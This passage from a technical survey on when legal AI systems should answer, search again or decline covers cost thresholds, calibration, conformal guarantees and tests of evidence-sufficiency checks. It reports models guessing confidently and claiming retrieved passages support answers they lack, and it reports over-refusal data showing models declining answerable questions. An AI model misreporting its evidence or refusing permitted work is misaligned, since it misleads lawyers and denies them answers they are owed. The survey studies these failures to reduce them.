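The decision layer can evaluate another search in the same way. Suppose q is 60%, and a further search costs 0.5 and has a 40% chance of finding the missing provision, which would cut q to 5%. If the search succeeds, the system answers at an expected cost of 1. If it fails, the system escalates at a cost of 4. The expected total cost is 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.3, which is less than the cost of escalating immediately, so the system should search first. If the chance of success were only 10%, the total would be 4.2, and the system should escalate immediately.

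The example assumes that the check misses the same share of errors at every q, but readers who see a flag on every answer may stop checking. It also treats all wrong answers to a question as equally harmful. Telling someone they have 60 days to appeal when they have 30 is usually worse than the reverse, because they may file too late.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The example takes q as given. It could come from the generator's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, but common tests give developers little reason to make models act on that estimate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep guessing because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scheme, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining, so a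 model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1−t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of

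p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

This is Chow's rule written as a test score. In the first example, where an error cost 20 and declining cost 4, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The matching penalty for a wrong answer is 0.8/0.2, or 4 points. A firm can therefore calculate the penalty from its own costs and use it to grade competing products.

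Even with retrieval, as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. This incentive should matter less often if the search usually succeeds, but a legal AI system most needs to decline the questions on which the search fails.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Although o4-mini has the higher accuracy, it answered 97% of the questions and was wrong on 79% of those, while GPT-5-mini answered 37% and was wrong on 57%. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions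 and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini guessed far more and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. It knew at least as much as o4-mini, and its accuracy had been lower before because it declined more questions.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, which fell from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, but with one point deducted per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero.

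This evidence shows that the incentive exists and encourages guessing, but not how much of today's guessing it causes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring that in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, because they study training itself. They report that rewarding models only for correct answers often makes them worse calibrated and more likely to give wrong answers in other subjects. Their alternative adds a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that claims 90% confidence and is wrong loses 0.81, while one that claims 50% loses 0.25. They found that this improved both accuracy and calibration.

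Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a penalty. A lawyer who asks about an appeal deadline won't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. The decision layer could state the penalty for them, using the firm's costs for that kind of question, but the model would still have to judge accurately how likely it is to be right. None of the four models in the 2026 test did. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

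### When the estimate of error is wrong

Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows this for classifiers and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In law, the nearest equivalent is probably a threshold for each type of question, since a score of 0.8 may mean something different for a filing deadline than for a question about reasonable care. Mao describes a broader objection from Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who argued in 2016 that thresholds on a model's confidence are generally suboptimal unless the model is the best possible one. They proposed training a separate function to decide when to reject. This supports using a separate layer to decide when to abstain, based on both the coverage report and the model's confidence.

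A confidence score helps a system decide which answers to withhold only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and a calibrated score may not do that. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, 85.8% of the answers were right, so a system that reported 85.8% confidence for every answer would be perfectly calibrated overall but couldn't use that score to choose which answers to withhold. If a score separates right answers from wrong ones well, a firm can correct the percentages later from test results.

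Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising a score threshold never reduces accuracy among the remaining answers if and only if there is no range of scores in which answers are more accurate, on average, than those above it. Doku calls such a range an inversion zone. This follows because accuracy above a low threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy above a higher threshold and the accuracy between the two. If the answers in between are more accurate, removing them lowers the average.

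Legal collections could easily produce inversion zones. Suppose a legislature replaces a heavily litigated statute. The collection still holds hundreds of cases on the old text, so questions about the statute retrieve many agreeing passages with high similarity scores, but the answers are wrong. Questions about a rarely litigated provision that hasn't changed may get lower scores but correct answers. Raising the threshold would then remove correct answers and keep wrong ones.

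Doku found a similar pattern outside law, in experiments that separated uncertainty caused by missing data from uncertainty caused by changed circumstances. When data were merely sparse, declining the least certain cases improved accuracy almost steadily in film recommendations, online shopping and clinical triage. When film tastes changed over time, a score based on the number of past observations broke this pattern of improvement three times, as often as declining at random. Scores that used recent behaviour or disagreement between several models broke it once or twice. None of these systems was a language model, but the result supports checking legal dates separately rather than relying on a confidence score to reflect them.

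### What a conformal guarantee covers

A firm can also set its threshold from test results, without trusting the model's stated probabilities at all. Conformal methods do this and add a statistical guarantee. They were first developed to produce sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. Doku credits a more general version, which can control other kinds of error, to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2024. Applied to abstention, it works like this:

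1. Run the system on n questions with known answers, and record each confidence score and whether the answer was right.
2. Choose the largest acceptable chance of giving a wrong answer, such as 5%.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would have given, k.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than 5%.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the system getting the next question wrong. With 1,000 test questions, k can be as high as 49. In the invented test, the system could answer the top two groups, which together have 32 wrong answers, and part of the third.

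The chance of a wrong answer to the next question is guaranteed to be at most 5%, averaged over the possible test sets and next questions. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, but the system declines more often if the model is poor.

But the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 20% of questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. A lawyer reading an answer cares about the error rate among answered questions. That rate is harder to control this way because, with inversion zones, it can rise as the threshold rises, even though the number of wrong answers can only fall.

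The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the new question could just as well have been one of the test questions. A change in the mix of questions breaks this assumption. Suppose 90% of the test questions are about contracts, and the system answers 2% of them wrongly. The other 10% are about immigration, and it answers 20% of those wrongly. The overall rate of wrong answers is 3.8%. If the firm then opens an immigration practice and the mix becomes half and half, the rate rises to 11%, although neither the system nor the threshold has changed. The guarantee covers only the average, so it allowed a 20% rate on immigration questions even before the mix changed.

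A change in the law is harder to notice. After an amendment, some answers marked correct in the test set are wrong, but the system's scores may stay the same. A firm that recalibrates with these outdated answers will get the same threshold and wrongly believe it is still reliable.

Doku notes that researchers have developed conformal methods for data that drift over time, which can often restore the guarantee by changing how the threshold is set. These methods would be difficult to use in law if they need to learn quickly which answers were wrong, since an error in a contract may not surface for years. The guarantee limits only wrong answers, so a system whose score no longer separates good answers from bad ones can satisfy it by declining almost everything.

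### How many test questions a firm needs

Suppose a system answers all 300 test questions correctly. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 300 correct answers is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. A single mistake in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

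As a rough guide, if a system makes no errors in n answers, its error rate is at most 3/n. To show an error rate below 0.1%, a firm would need about 3,000 answers without a mistake. Shanivendra's tax system had 55 test questions, so even a perfect score would only have shown that its error rate was at most about 5%.

Only answered questions count towards the 300. A firm would need about 430 questions to get 300 answers at an answer rate of 70%, and 750 at 40%. If it wants the same assurance for each of five practice areas, it needs 300 answers in each. It must also test on questions it did not use to set the threshold. If it adjusts the threshold until the errors disappear from a test set, a perfect score on that set no longer supports the 1% limit.

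The number of correct answers needed depends on the stakes. In the three-action example, the system should answer when q is below about 7%, and 42 correct answers in a row would support that limit. When a wrong answer carries a loss of 200, the limit is 0.7%, and the firm would need about 420. The test questions should score just above the threshold for answering, because a long run of correct answers to easy questions doesn't show that borderline ones are safe to answer.

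## Experiments on judging the evidence before an answer is written

A system can estimate its chance of error from the evidence as well as from the generator's confidence. Before the generator writes anything, an evidence check judges whether the retrieved passages contain an answer to the question. If they don't, the decision layer can search again or escalate without generating an answer it would discard. Most tests of such checks use encyclopedia questions, but a few from 2026 use statutes and regulations.

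### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard definition, under which passages are sufficient context for a question if there is a plausible answer given the information in them. A plausible answer only has to be the right kind of answer, such as a location for a question about someone's birthplace. Because the definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, a system can apply it to a live question, but passages can be sufficient and still wrong. A repealed statute that states a clear deadline is sufficient context for a question about that deadline, so an evidence check can't replace the date and status fields in a coverage report.

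Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory count as insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage saying that he lives in Paris isn't enough, because he might live in Paris, Texas. A second passage saying that he took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the evidence sufficient. The judge may combine facts from several passages but may not assume facts that are missing. For example, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to conclude that Bob was born there.

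To test whether a model can apply this definition, the researchers labelled 115 sets of questions and passages by hand. They made the set hard on purpose, so passages often mention the person in the question without giving the answer. The prompt tells the model to list the steps needed to reach an answer, including any assumptions hidden in the question, and to work through them before giving a verdict. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 93% of the time with one worked example in its prompt, and 87% of the time without it. With only 115 cases, its true accuracy with the example could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

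The same work showed that models abstain less once they have passages to read. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without retrieval and 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. But on the hand-labelled cases with insufficient passages, five models gave wrong answers between 15.4% and 40.4% of the time. For some models, insufficient passages seem to be worse than none. Chen and colleagues quote a result from Joren and colleagues in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

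These models all date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The definition and the method are less dated, and later experiments build on both.

### Right answers from insufficient passages

The simplest policy is to decline whenever the judge finds the passages insufficient. Joren and colleagues argue against it because it would discard many correct answers. The stronger models were still right on 35–62% of those cases. Some of the questions were yes-or-no or offered two options, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. In others, the passages supplied part of the information needed and the model filled in the rest from its training. Sometimes the model could answer from its training alone, and sometimes the judge had mislabelled the passages.

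The loss looks smaller on the hand-labelled cases, of which 52 had insufficient passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 5 of these right and 21 wrong, and abstained on the rest. Declining all 52 would have lost 5 correct answers and avoided 21 errors. Declining is much less attractive for GPT-4o, which got 12 right and 8 wrong. Even so, if the penalty is 20 for an error and 4 for declining, as in the first example of Chow's rule, declining is better for both models, because even GPT-4o was wrong in 40% of the answers it gave.

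Chen and colleagues reply to the objection more directly. They argue that a correct answer from memory shows what the model knows, which may be out of date, but doesn't show whether the documents support the answer. It is evidence of support only if the model's knowledge already agrees with the documents, and retrieval exists for the cases where it doesn't. They support this argument with results on NeoQA, a test set built from invented news stories that no model can have memorised. Four methods that judge the evidence by examining a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, where 0.5 is chance. Chen and colleagues' own method, which reads only the question and the passages, scored 0.773.

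In legal work, the strength of the objection depends on the documents. A client's contracts and emails are like the invented news, since a model is unlikely to have seen them. A much-cited federal rule is more like trivia, and the model may well remember it correctly. Even then, the system should only use a remembered answer to guide another search, or present it with a flag.

Joren and colleagues propose combining the two signals. A smaller model labels the passages as sufficient or insufficient, and the generator estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to past results, combines the two into one score, and the system abstains if the score falls below a threshold. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, over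 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, when the system answered only the questions with the highest scores. For the same model on MuSiQue, a harder set, the fitted formula gave the sufficiency label no weight, so there was no gain.

The generator must answer first in this design, so it saves no computation. The labelling model had a short context window, so the researchers split the passages into chunks and accepted the whole set if any one chunk looked sufficient. This method would be risky with statutes, where a rule and its exception may fall in different chunks.

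### RINSE and its three readers

Chen and colleagues wanted a check that used little enough compute to run on every question before an answer is written. Their scorer, RINSE (September 2026), has three parts, one for each way they found that evidence can be inadequate.

The *content reader* looks for parts of the question that no passage covers. It splits the question into overlapping pieces of about four words and uses shared words and a small ranking model to find the best match for each piece among the passages. In the Veterans Affairs example, the piece that names the department would have no good match in the 30-day paragraph, which could reveal the gap.

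The *span reader* is a small model trained to pick out the words in a passage that answer a question, or to choose "no answer". Its score for a passage is how much higher it rates the best candidate words than "no answer", and RINSE keeps the highest score from any passage.

The *latent reader* uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to process the question and the five highest-ranked passages together. RINSE takes the numbers that represent the model's internal state partway through and measures how closely they resemble the states that sufficient evidence produced in training. It does not prompt the model for a verdict.

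The final score adds the three:

s(q, E) = Σ [h(q, E) − c(|E|) − μ] / σ

Here q is the question, E is the set of passages, |E| is the number of passages, and h is one reader's raw score. Raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, so c subtracts the usual score for a set of that size. Subtracting the average μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ puts the three readers' scores on the same scale, so they count equally. To use invented numbers, if the content reader's result is 1 standard deviation above average, the span reader's is 2 below, and the latent reader's is 0.5 below, the total is −1.5, as might happen when the passages are on topic but don't contain an answer.

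The researchers measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often a method gives the higher score to the sufficient member of a matched pair. A tie counts as half, so chance is 0.5. They compared RINSE with ten earlier methods and with GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model given Joren and colleagues' sufficiency prompt.

| Method | Average of six test sets | Near-miss questions (SQuAD 2.0) | Invented news (NeoQA) | Real search results |
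|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 | 0.773 | 0.813 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.799 | 0.676 | 0.800 |
| Self-RAG's relevance model | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

RINSE took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor. The slowest 5% of questions took about 600 milliseconds or more, mostly because of the ranking model.

RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna may partly reflect how GPT-6 Luna was scored. GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which tied on 26–57% of the pairs, depending on the test set. A graded score from the same model might break many of those ties correctly. RINSE did worst on SQuAD 2.0, where both GPT-6 Luna and Self-RAG beat it. People wrote the unanswerable questions in that set about the very passage supplied. These questions are probably the closest to a lawyer's, so a law firm can't assume that RINSE would keep its overall lead. Longer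 lists of passages also made the task harder. Adding the same 20 passages from other questions to both sides of every pair lowered RINSE's average from 0.847 to 0.804.

### From ranking pairs to stopping answers

Chen and colleagues told 12 generators to decline when the passages were insufficient, but the models often answered anyway, so a separate check might help. Each model received 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 without. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Phi-4 answered the fewest insufficient cases, 40.0%, but refused 18.3% of the sufficient ones. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the insufficient cases and refused 27.0% of the sufficient ones, while Qwen3-32B, more than twice its size, answered 48.7% and refused 11.7%.

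When the researchers put RINSE in front of these generators, with a threshold chosen on other data, the average share of insufficient cases answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%. The share of sufficient cases answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%, and the check saved 13.3% of generation time. The result is modest for a method that ranks pairs correctly 84% of the time. Ranking is easier because it compares two versions of the same example, while a working system receives only one version and must use the same threshold for every question.

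Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how often the retrieved passages are insufficient. Suppose that all answers from insufficient passages are wrong and all answers from sufficient ones are right. If an error carries a penalty of 20 and declining carries a penalty of 4, each error avoided lowers the total penalty by 16 and each right answer lost raises it by 4. Per 100 questions with insufficient passages, the check avoids 12.5 errors and lowers the total by 200. Per 100 questions with sufficient passages, it loses 7.8 right answers and raises the total by about 31. The check therefore lowers the total penalty only if more than about 13% of questions have insufficient passages. A firm with a very complete collection and a good retriever might do better without this check at this threshold.

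### How test sets give the answer away

To test an evidence check, researchers need passages they know are insufficient, but the easy ways of making them leave clues that a program can detect without judging the evidence. Chen and colleagues give the example "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. Deleting the second passage makes the evidence insufficient, but a program can detect the change by counting passages. Replacing it with a passage about an award the film won keeps the count the same, but the new passage may share fewer words with the question, which a program can also detect.

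Such clues can be very strong. On one test set, if I recall correctly, counting passages scored 0.891. On HotpotQA, counting how many of the question's important words appeared in the worst-matching passage scored 0.941, compared with 0.853 for RINSE. Simple word overlap also scored nearly perfectly against unrelated questions. A vendor could truthfully report such a score for a product that would still miss most of the gaps that matter to a lawyer.

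RINSE scores lower when these clues are controlled for. On IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, its score fell from 0.926 to 0.773, level with GPT-6 Luna. On HotpotQA pairs that tied on the important-words measure, it scored 0.776, still ahead of GPT-6 Luna's 0.709. Some of the 0.837 average therefore probably reflects clues in the test sets. Passages in 97.8% of the MuSiQue question groups also share sentences with the span reader's training data.

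A firm building its own test should avoid off-topic questions and simple deletions. It could take a question whose answer is in its collection and replace the relevant provision with a similar one from another state or period. It should then try to tell the two versions apart by passage count and by word overlap, since the test is too easy if either measure separates them well.

### Failed searches as a sign of absence

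Unlike an embedding search, a keyword search can return no results. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) use this property in LogicalRAG, a system described in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*. A language model writes searches with AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases, and the database returns only documents that meet those conditions. If nothing matches, the model can loosen the conditions and try again, up to eight searches. Repeated failure suggests that the collection lacks the answer.

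Zeng and colleagues compared LogicalRAG with a system that followed the same search procedure but combined keyword and embedding search. They took 400 questions from each of three test sets and removed the passages that supported the answers. LogicalRAG declined 82.8% of these questions and answered 8.3% incorrectly, while the comparison system declined 76.7% and answered 12.8% incorrectly. The systems answered the remaining 9.0% and 10.5% correctly without the supporting passages. Zeng and colleagues credit LogicalRAG's improvement to the clearer signal from a failed search. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause from other differences between the two kinds of search.

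LogicalRAG needs a capable model to write the searches. On ordinary answerable questions over a collection the size of Wikipedia, it matched the comparison system when both used Qwen3.5-Plus, but trailed by three percentage points with a much smaller model. On collections of 6,000 to 11,000 passages, it trailed even with Qwen3.5-Plus, scoring 78.4% to the comparison system's 80.7%.

An empty result shows only that the search words are absent. A client may write "fired" where the statute has "discharged", and a search for the client's word would wrongly suggest that there is no rule. An empty result should be stronger evidence when the search is for a case name, section number or defined term, since these seldom vary. In the invented non-compete example, the failed search for "nurse non-compete" would be weak evidence by itself, but stronger alongside an inventory showing that the collection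 lacks the health professions title.

### When lawyers can disagree about sufficiency

General-knowledge tests rest on the assumption that careful readers will agree on whether a set of passages answers the question. That is reasonable for a question about a director's year of birth, but in law the dispute itself may be over whether the authorities are enough to support a conclusion.

*Relevance* and *sufficiency* also have established meanings in the law of evidence. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on AI memory systems, takes these meanings from the legal scholar Pardo. A single exhibit is relevant if it bears on a fact that matters, while the whole record is sufficient if a reasonable fact-finder could reach the finding from it. Reasonable fact-finders could reach opposite findings on the same record, so sufficiency in this sense doesn't require a single definite answer.

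Evidence checks usually require the retrieved passages to support a single answer. Joren and colleagues treat contradictory passages as insufficient, and *SURE-RAG* does the same with unresolved conflict between passages. But if two appellate courts have ruled in opposite ways and no higher court has settled the question, passages from both rulings may be everything a lawyer needs, because the correct answer is that the courts are divided. A check built on the usual definition would decline to answer, even though the collection covered the question fully. A legal version needs a separate label for conflicts of authority, so that the system can report them.

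Models may find that label hard to apply. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in a recent automated fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence.

A check can also be too lenient. *L-MARS* (2025), a legal research system, has a model judge whether search results are good enough to answer a bar-exam question. The model is told to accept them if at least one result contains a specific rule, statute, holding or exception that directly addresses the core issue. By that standard, the 30-day paragraph would probably be enough for the Veterans Affairs question. A stricter judge might notice that the paragraph refers to exceptions it doesn't reproduce. But if an exception is in a separate statute that none of the passages mention, the judge can notice the gap only if it already knows the law.

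Even experts miss provisions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested research tools against a compilation of state unemployment law by the US Department of Labor. One tool, STARA, at first scored 83%. The researchers then checked its apparent mistakes against the state codes and found that many were valid provisions the department had left out, which raised the score to 92%. A test of evidence coverage that relied on the department's list would have labelled some incomplete sets of provisions as complete.

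The client's facts may also be missing. Unlike the SPEC system of Afane and colleagues, none of these checks looks for missing client facts separately.

### Tests on legal text

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on South Korean fire-safety law. An Act there often leaves the details to a decree, which in turn leaves them to a technical standard, so the answer may be several documents away from the provision that matches the question. For example, one rule defines a "windowless floor" by comparing the area of its openings with the floor area, but the method for measuring floor area is in a decree under the Building Act.

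The researchers used GPT-4o to write multiple-choice questions that require two linked provisions to answer. They discarded 1,076 questions that a model could answer from the first provision alone, as well as other faulty ones, and kept 3,395. Each model answered with no documents, with both provisions, and with only the first. When a model had only the first provision, the researchers told it to choose "cannot be determined" if the evidence was insufficient, and that was always the correct choice.

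| Model | Correct with no documents | Correct with both provisions | Correct with one withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% |

Qwen3-32B was the best model when it had both provisions, but it answered 46% of the questions it should have declined. A buyer who looked only at the middle column would prefer it to GPT-4o. Further training on legal text made both Qwen models more accurate when they had both provisions, but less able to recognise when one was missing.

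The models had an easier task than a working system does, because they were given the option to decline. But all of them did fairly well with no documents, so some of the answers counted as failures were probably correct statements of Korean law. Those answers were still failures, because the provision that would justify them wasn't in the documents provided. The questions are also synthetic, and none of these models is current.

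Gaps of this kind seem to be common in real searches. Chae and colleagues also collected 876 questions people had asked the National Fire Agency, along with the provisions officials cited in reply. The best retrieval method, which follows citations from one provision to another, found only 54.7% of the relevant provisions in its top ten results. At that level, far more than 13% of questions would lack some of their evidence. A check like RINSE would then be worth using if it worked as well on statutes as it did on encyclopedia text, but nobody appears to have tested that yet.

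*CALRK-Bench* (2026), another Korean benchmark, goes further by testing whether models can identify what is missing. Each question supplies all the statutes needed, only some of them, or an inappropriate one. The model must pick the missing statute or choose "no additional legal reference". This is close to what a coverage report requires, but all 279 questions come from just 22 consultation cases.

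Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, studied questions on Mexican financial regulation, such as deadlines and monetary limits. Their system treated a question as covered if a retrieved passage passed a similarity threshold. For 35 of the 135 questions treated as covered, the retrieved passages lacked some or all of the facts needed for the answer. An earlier attempt to improve retrieval had raised the number of questions passing the threshold from 25 to 44 out of 50, but the system retrieved the passages that answered the question in only one more case.

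The choice of model hardly mattered once the evidence was complete. Eleven models, from small open ones to Claude Fable 5, scored between 96.9% and 100% on the 98 questions with full evidence. Without passages, ten of them got only 16 to 36 of the same questions right. On 56 other questions where the search had found nothing, the eleven models ranged from 33.9% to 89.3%. For simple regulatory lookups, a firm may therefore gain more from checking the evidence than from paying for a stronger generator. This wouldn't hold for questions that need more reasoning, where Magesh and colleagues found many errors despite good sources.

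The near-perfect scores are also somewhat circular, because the AI agents that labelled the evidence could see which models had failed on a question before deciding whether its passages were sufficient. No legal expert has checked the labels.

Hu and colleagues also tested nine of the models on the 35 questions whose evidence was incomplete or absent, using a prompt that required them always to answer. In 38% of responses, the model claimed that the passages supported an answer they didn't contain. It abstained in only 9%. A model assigned these labels too, without human review. On nine questions with no supporting evidence, at least one model gave the correct answer from memory, usually with a note that the fact came from outside the collection. A decision layer could turn that note into a flag if the model adds it reliably.

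## Experiments on prompting and training models to decline

An evidence check is a separate component that someone has to build, tune and run. It would be simpler if prompting or training could make the generator decline by itself. In the 2026 experiments, both approaches worked fairly well when the evidence was plainly missing, and much less well when a passage looked right but wasn't.

### Telling a model to decline

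Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took 1,000 general-knowledge questions and asked each one several times, changing only the quality of the passages. There were four conditions, each with five passages:

- *supportive*, where every passage comes from the material that answers the question;
- *degraded*, where two of the five are passages that the retriever ranked highly but that lack the answer;
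- *missing*, where all five lack the answer;
- *misleading*, where four lack the answer and a program has edited the fifth to support a wrong one.

A model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two. The test covered three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B), each under five policies. The first policy gave no guidance on abstaining. The second added an instruction to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, and the third also told the model to reason about whether they did before deciding. Of the other two policies, one compared the model's answer with the model's memory, and the other compared the passages with it.

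| Policy | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | False abstentions, supportive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) |
| Instruction plus reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with remembered answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check for contradiction with memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

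The last column covers only questions that the model got right with supportive passages under the plain instruction, which is why that policy scores zero.

With the instruction, no model answered more than 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. The 12 generators in Chen and colleagues' study received a similar instruction but answered at least 40% of insufficient cases. One likely reason for the difference is that Setiawan removed all the supporting passages, while an insufficient set in the other study could still hold part of the answer. Another is that Setiawan's output format required every response to fill in a field with either "answer" or "abstain". Even without guidance, Llama and Qwen answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing evidence in this format. A required decision field is easy to add, so developers might as well include one.

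With supportive passages, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions. Of those answers, 54.2% had been wrong and 45.8% had been right. At the earlier penalties of 20 for an error and 4 for declining, the benefit of avoiding the wrong answers outweighed the loss of the right ones.

### When a passage is plausible but false

One question asks who sang "I'm gonna run away from you". The supporting passage names Tami Lynn, and the edited version replaces her with Anne Archer. The edited passage is still fluent and on topic, and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it.

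Under the plain instruction, the models answered 41.6% of such questions on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA's multi-article questions to 74.3% for Llama on single-fact questions. The models repeated the planted name in 63% of the answers and gave the correct one in only 3%. Telling them to reason first barely helped. Setiawan explains that the models were told to judge whether the passages contain enough information, and in this condition they do, although the information is wrong. The same instruction would also fail to stop a model from relying on a superseded statute, such as the old Section 12 in the non-compete example.

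The last two policies try to use the model's memory to detect the false passage. In the first, the model answers once with the passages and once without them, and the system abstains if the second answer is confident and differs from the first. The second policy gives the answer from memory to a small model, which checks whether any passage contradicts it. Both policies cut the share of misleading questions the system answered to about 14%, but the first also discarded half of the correct answers, partly because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Setiawan presents these checks as diagnostic tools and doesn't recommend deploying them.

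They would be an even worse fit for law. Suppose a legislature shortens a filing deadline after the model's training ends. If the retriever finds the new deadline, it conflicts with the old one in the model's memory, and the system abstains even though it has retrieved the correct answer. If the retriever finds the old deadline, memory and passage agree, and the system gives the wrong answer. Something similar happened in the experiment when Llama answered misleading single-fact questions despite the contradiction check. None of its answers were right, because its memory and the passage supported the same wrong answer.

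The models did better on HotpotQA, abstaining on 81.7% of its misleading questions when averaged over all policies, compared with 52.4% of the misleading single-fact questions. Setiawan suggests that changing one name often breaks the chain of linked facts, and that the models detect the break. Cross-references between statutes might make an outdated provision detectable in the same way, though an old code is usually internally consistent.

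A clean edit was possible for only 532 of the 1,000 questions, and those were easier than the rest. All three models are small, so the 41.6% may not hold for a current commercial system.

### Declining with the answer in the prompt

Larger models can have the opposite problem. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, so that no model could answer from memory. They made 54 unanswerable versions by removing the supporting documents, and added six questions with contradictory or cut-off documents. Fifteen models answered in Japanese and in English, and were told to say so if the documents didn't support an answer.

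| Model | Correct on questions to decline (Japanese / English) | False abstentions (Japanese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% / 96.7% | 14.8% / 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% / 93.3% | 3.7% / 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% / 86.7% | 3.7% / 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% / 83.3% | 20.4% / 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the fifteen models at declining, but it also declined most often when it shouldn't have. In English, it mishandled 2 of the 60 questions it should have declined, compared with 4 for GPT-5. It declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions, compared with 5 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's two extra failures were wrong answers and Claude would have correctly answered the 15 extra questions it declined, Claude's caution avoids 32 penalty units but adds 60 at the penalties used above. It would reduce the total penalty only if an error were penalized more than 8.5 times as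 heavily as declining. That is quite possible for an error that leads to a missed appeal deadline, but not for one about a filing fee.

A difference of two questions is weak evidence, and GPT-5 may have been favoured because it helped write and translate the questions. But Claude's false abstentions rose from 8 on the Japanese questions to 20 on their English translations, so a firm that works in two languages would have to test both.

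Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both measures, so false abstention isn't always a result of caution. Some models failed to recognize that the documents contained the answer. Itai and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes refused when the answer had to be inferred, for example when a document gave a company's 2025 rank and how far it had risen since 2024, and the question asked for its 2024 rank. Nearly all the models had trouble with large tables that had been split into chunks and shuffled, and they often abstained even though every row was there. Fee schedules and tax tables are likely to cause the same problem, which can be fixed by keeping each table in one piece, without changing the prompt.

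### Training with the evidence removed

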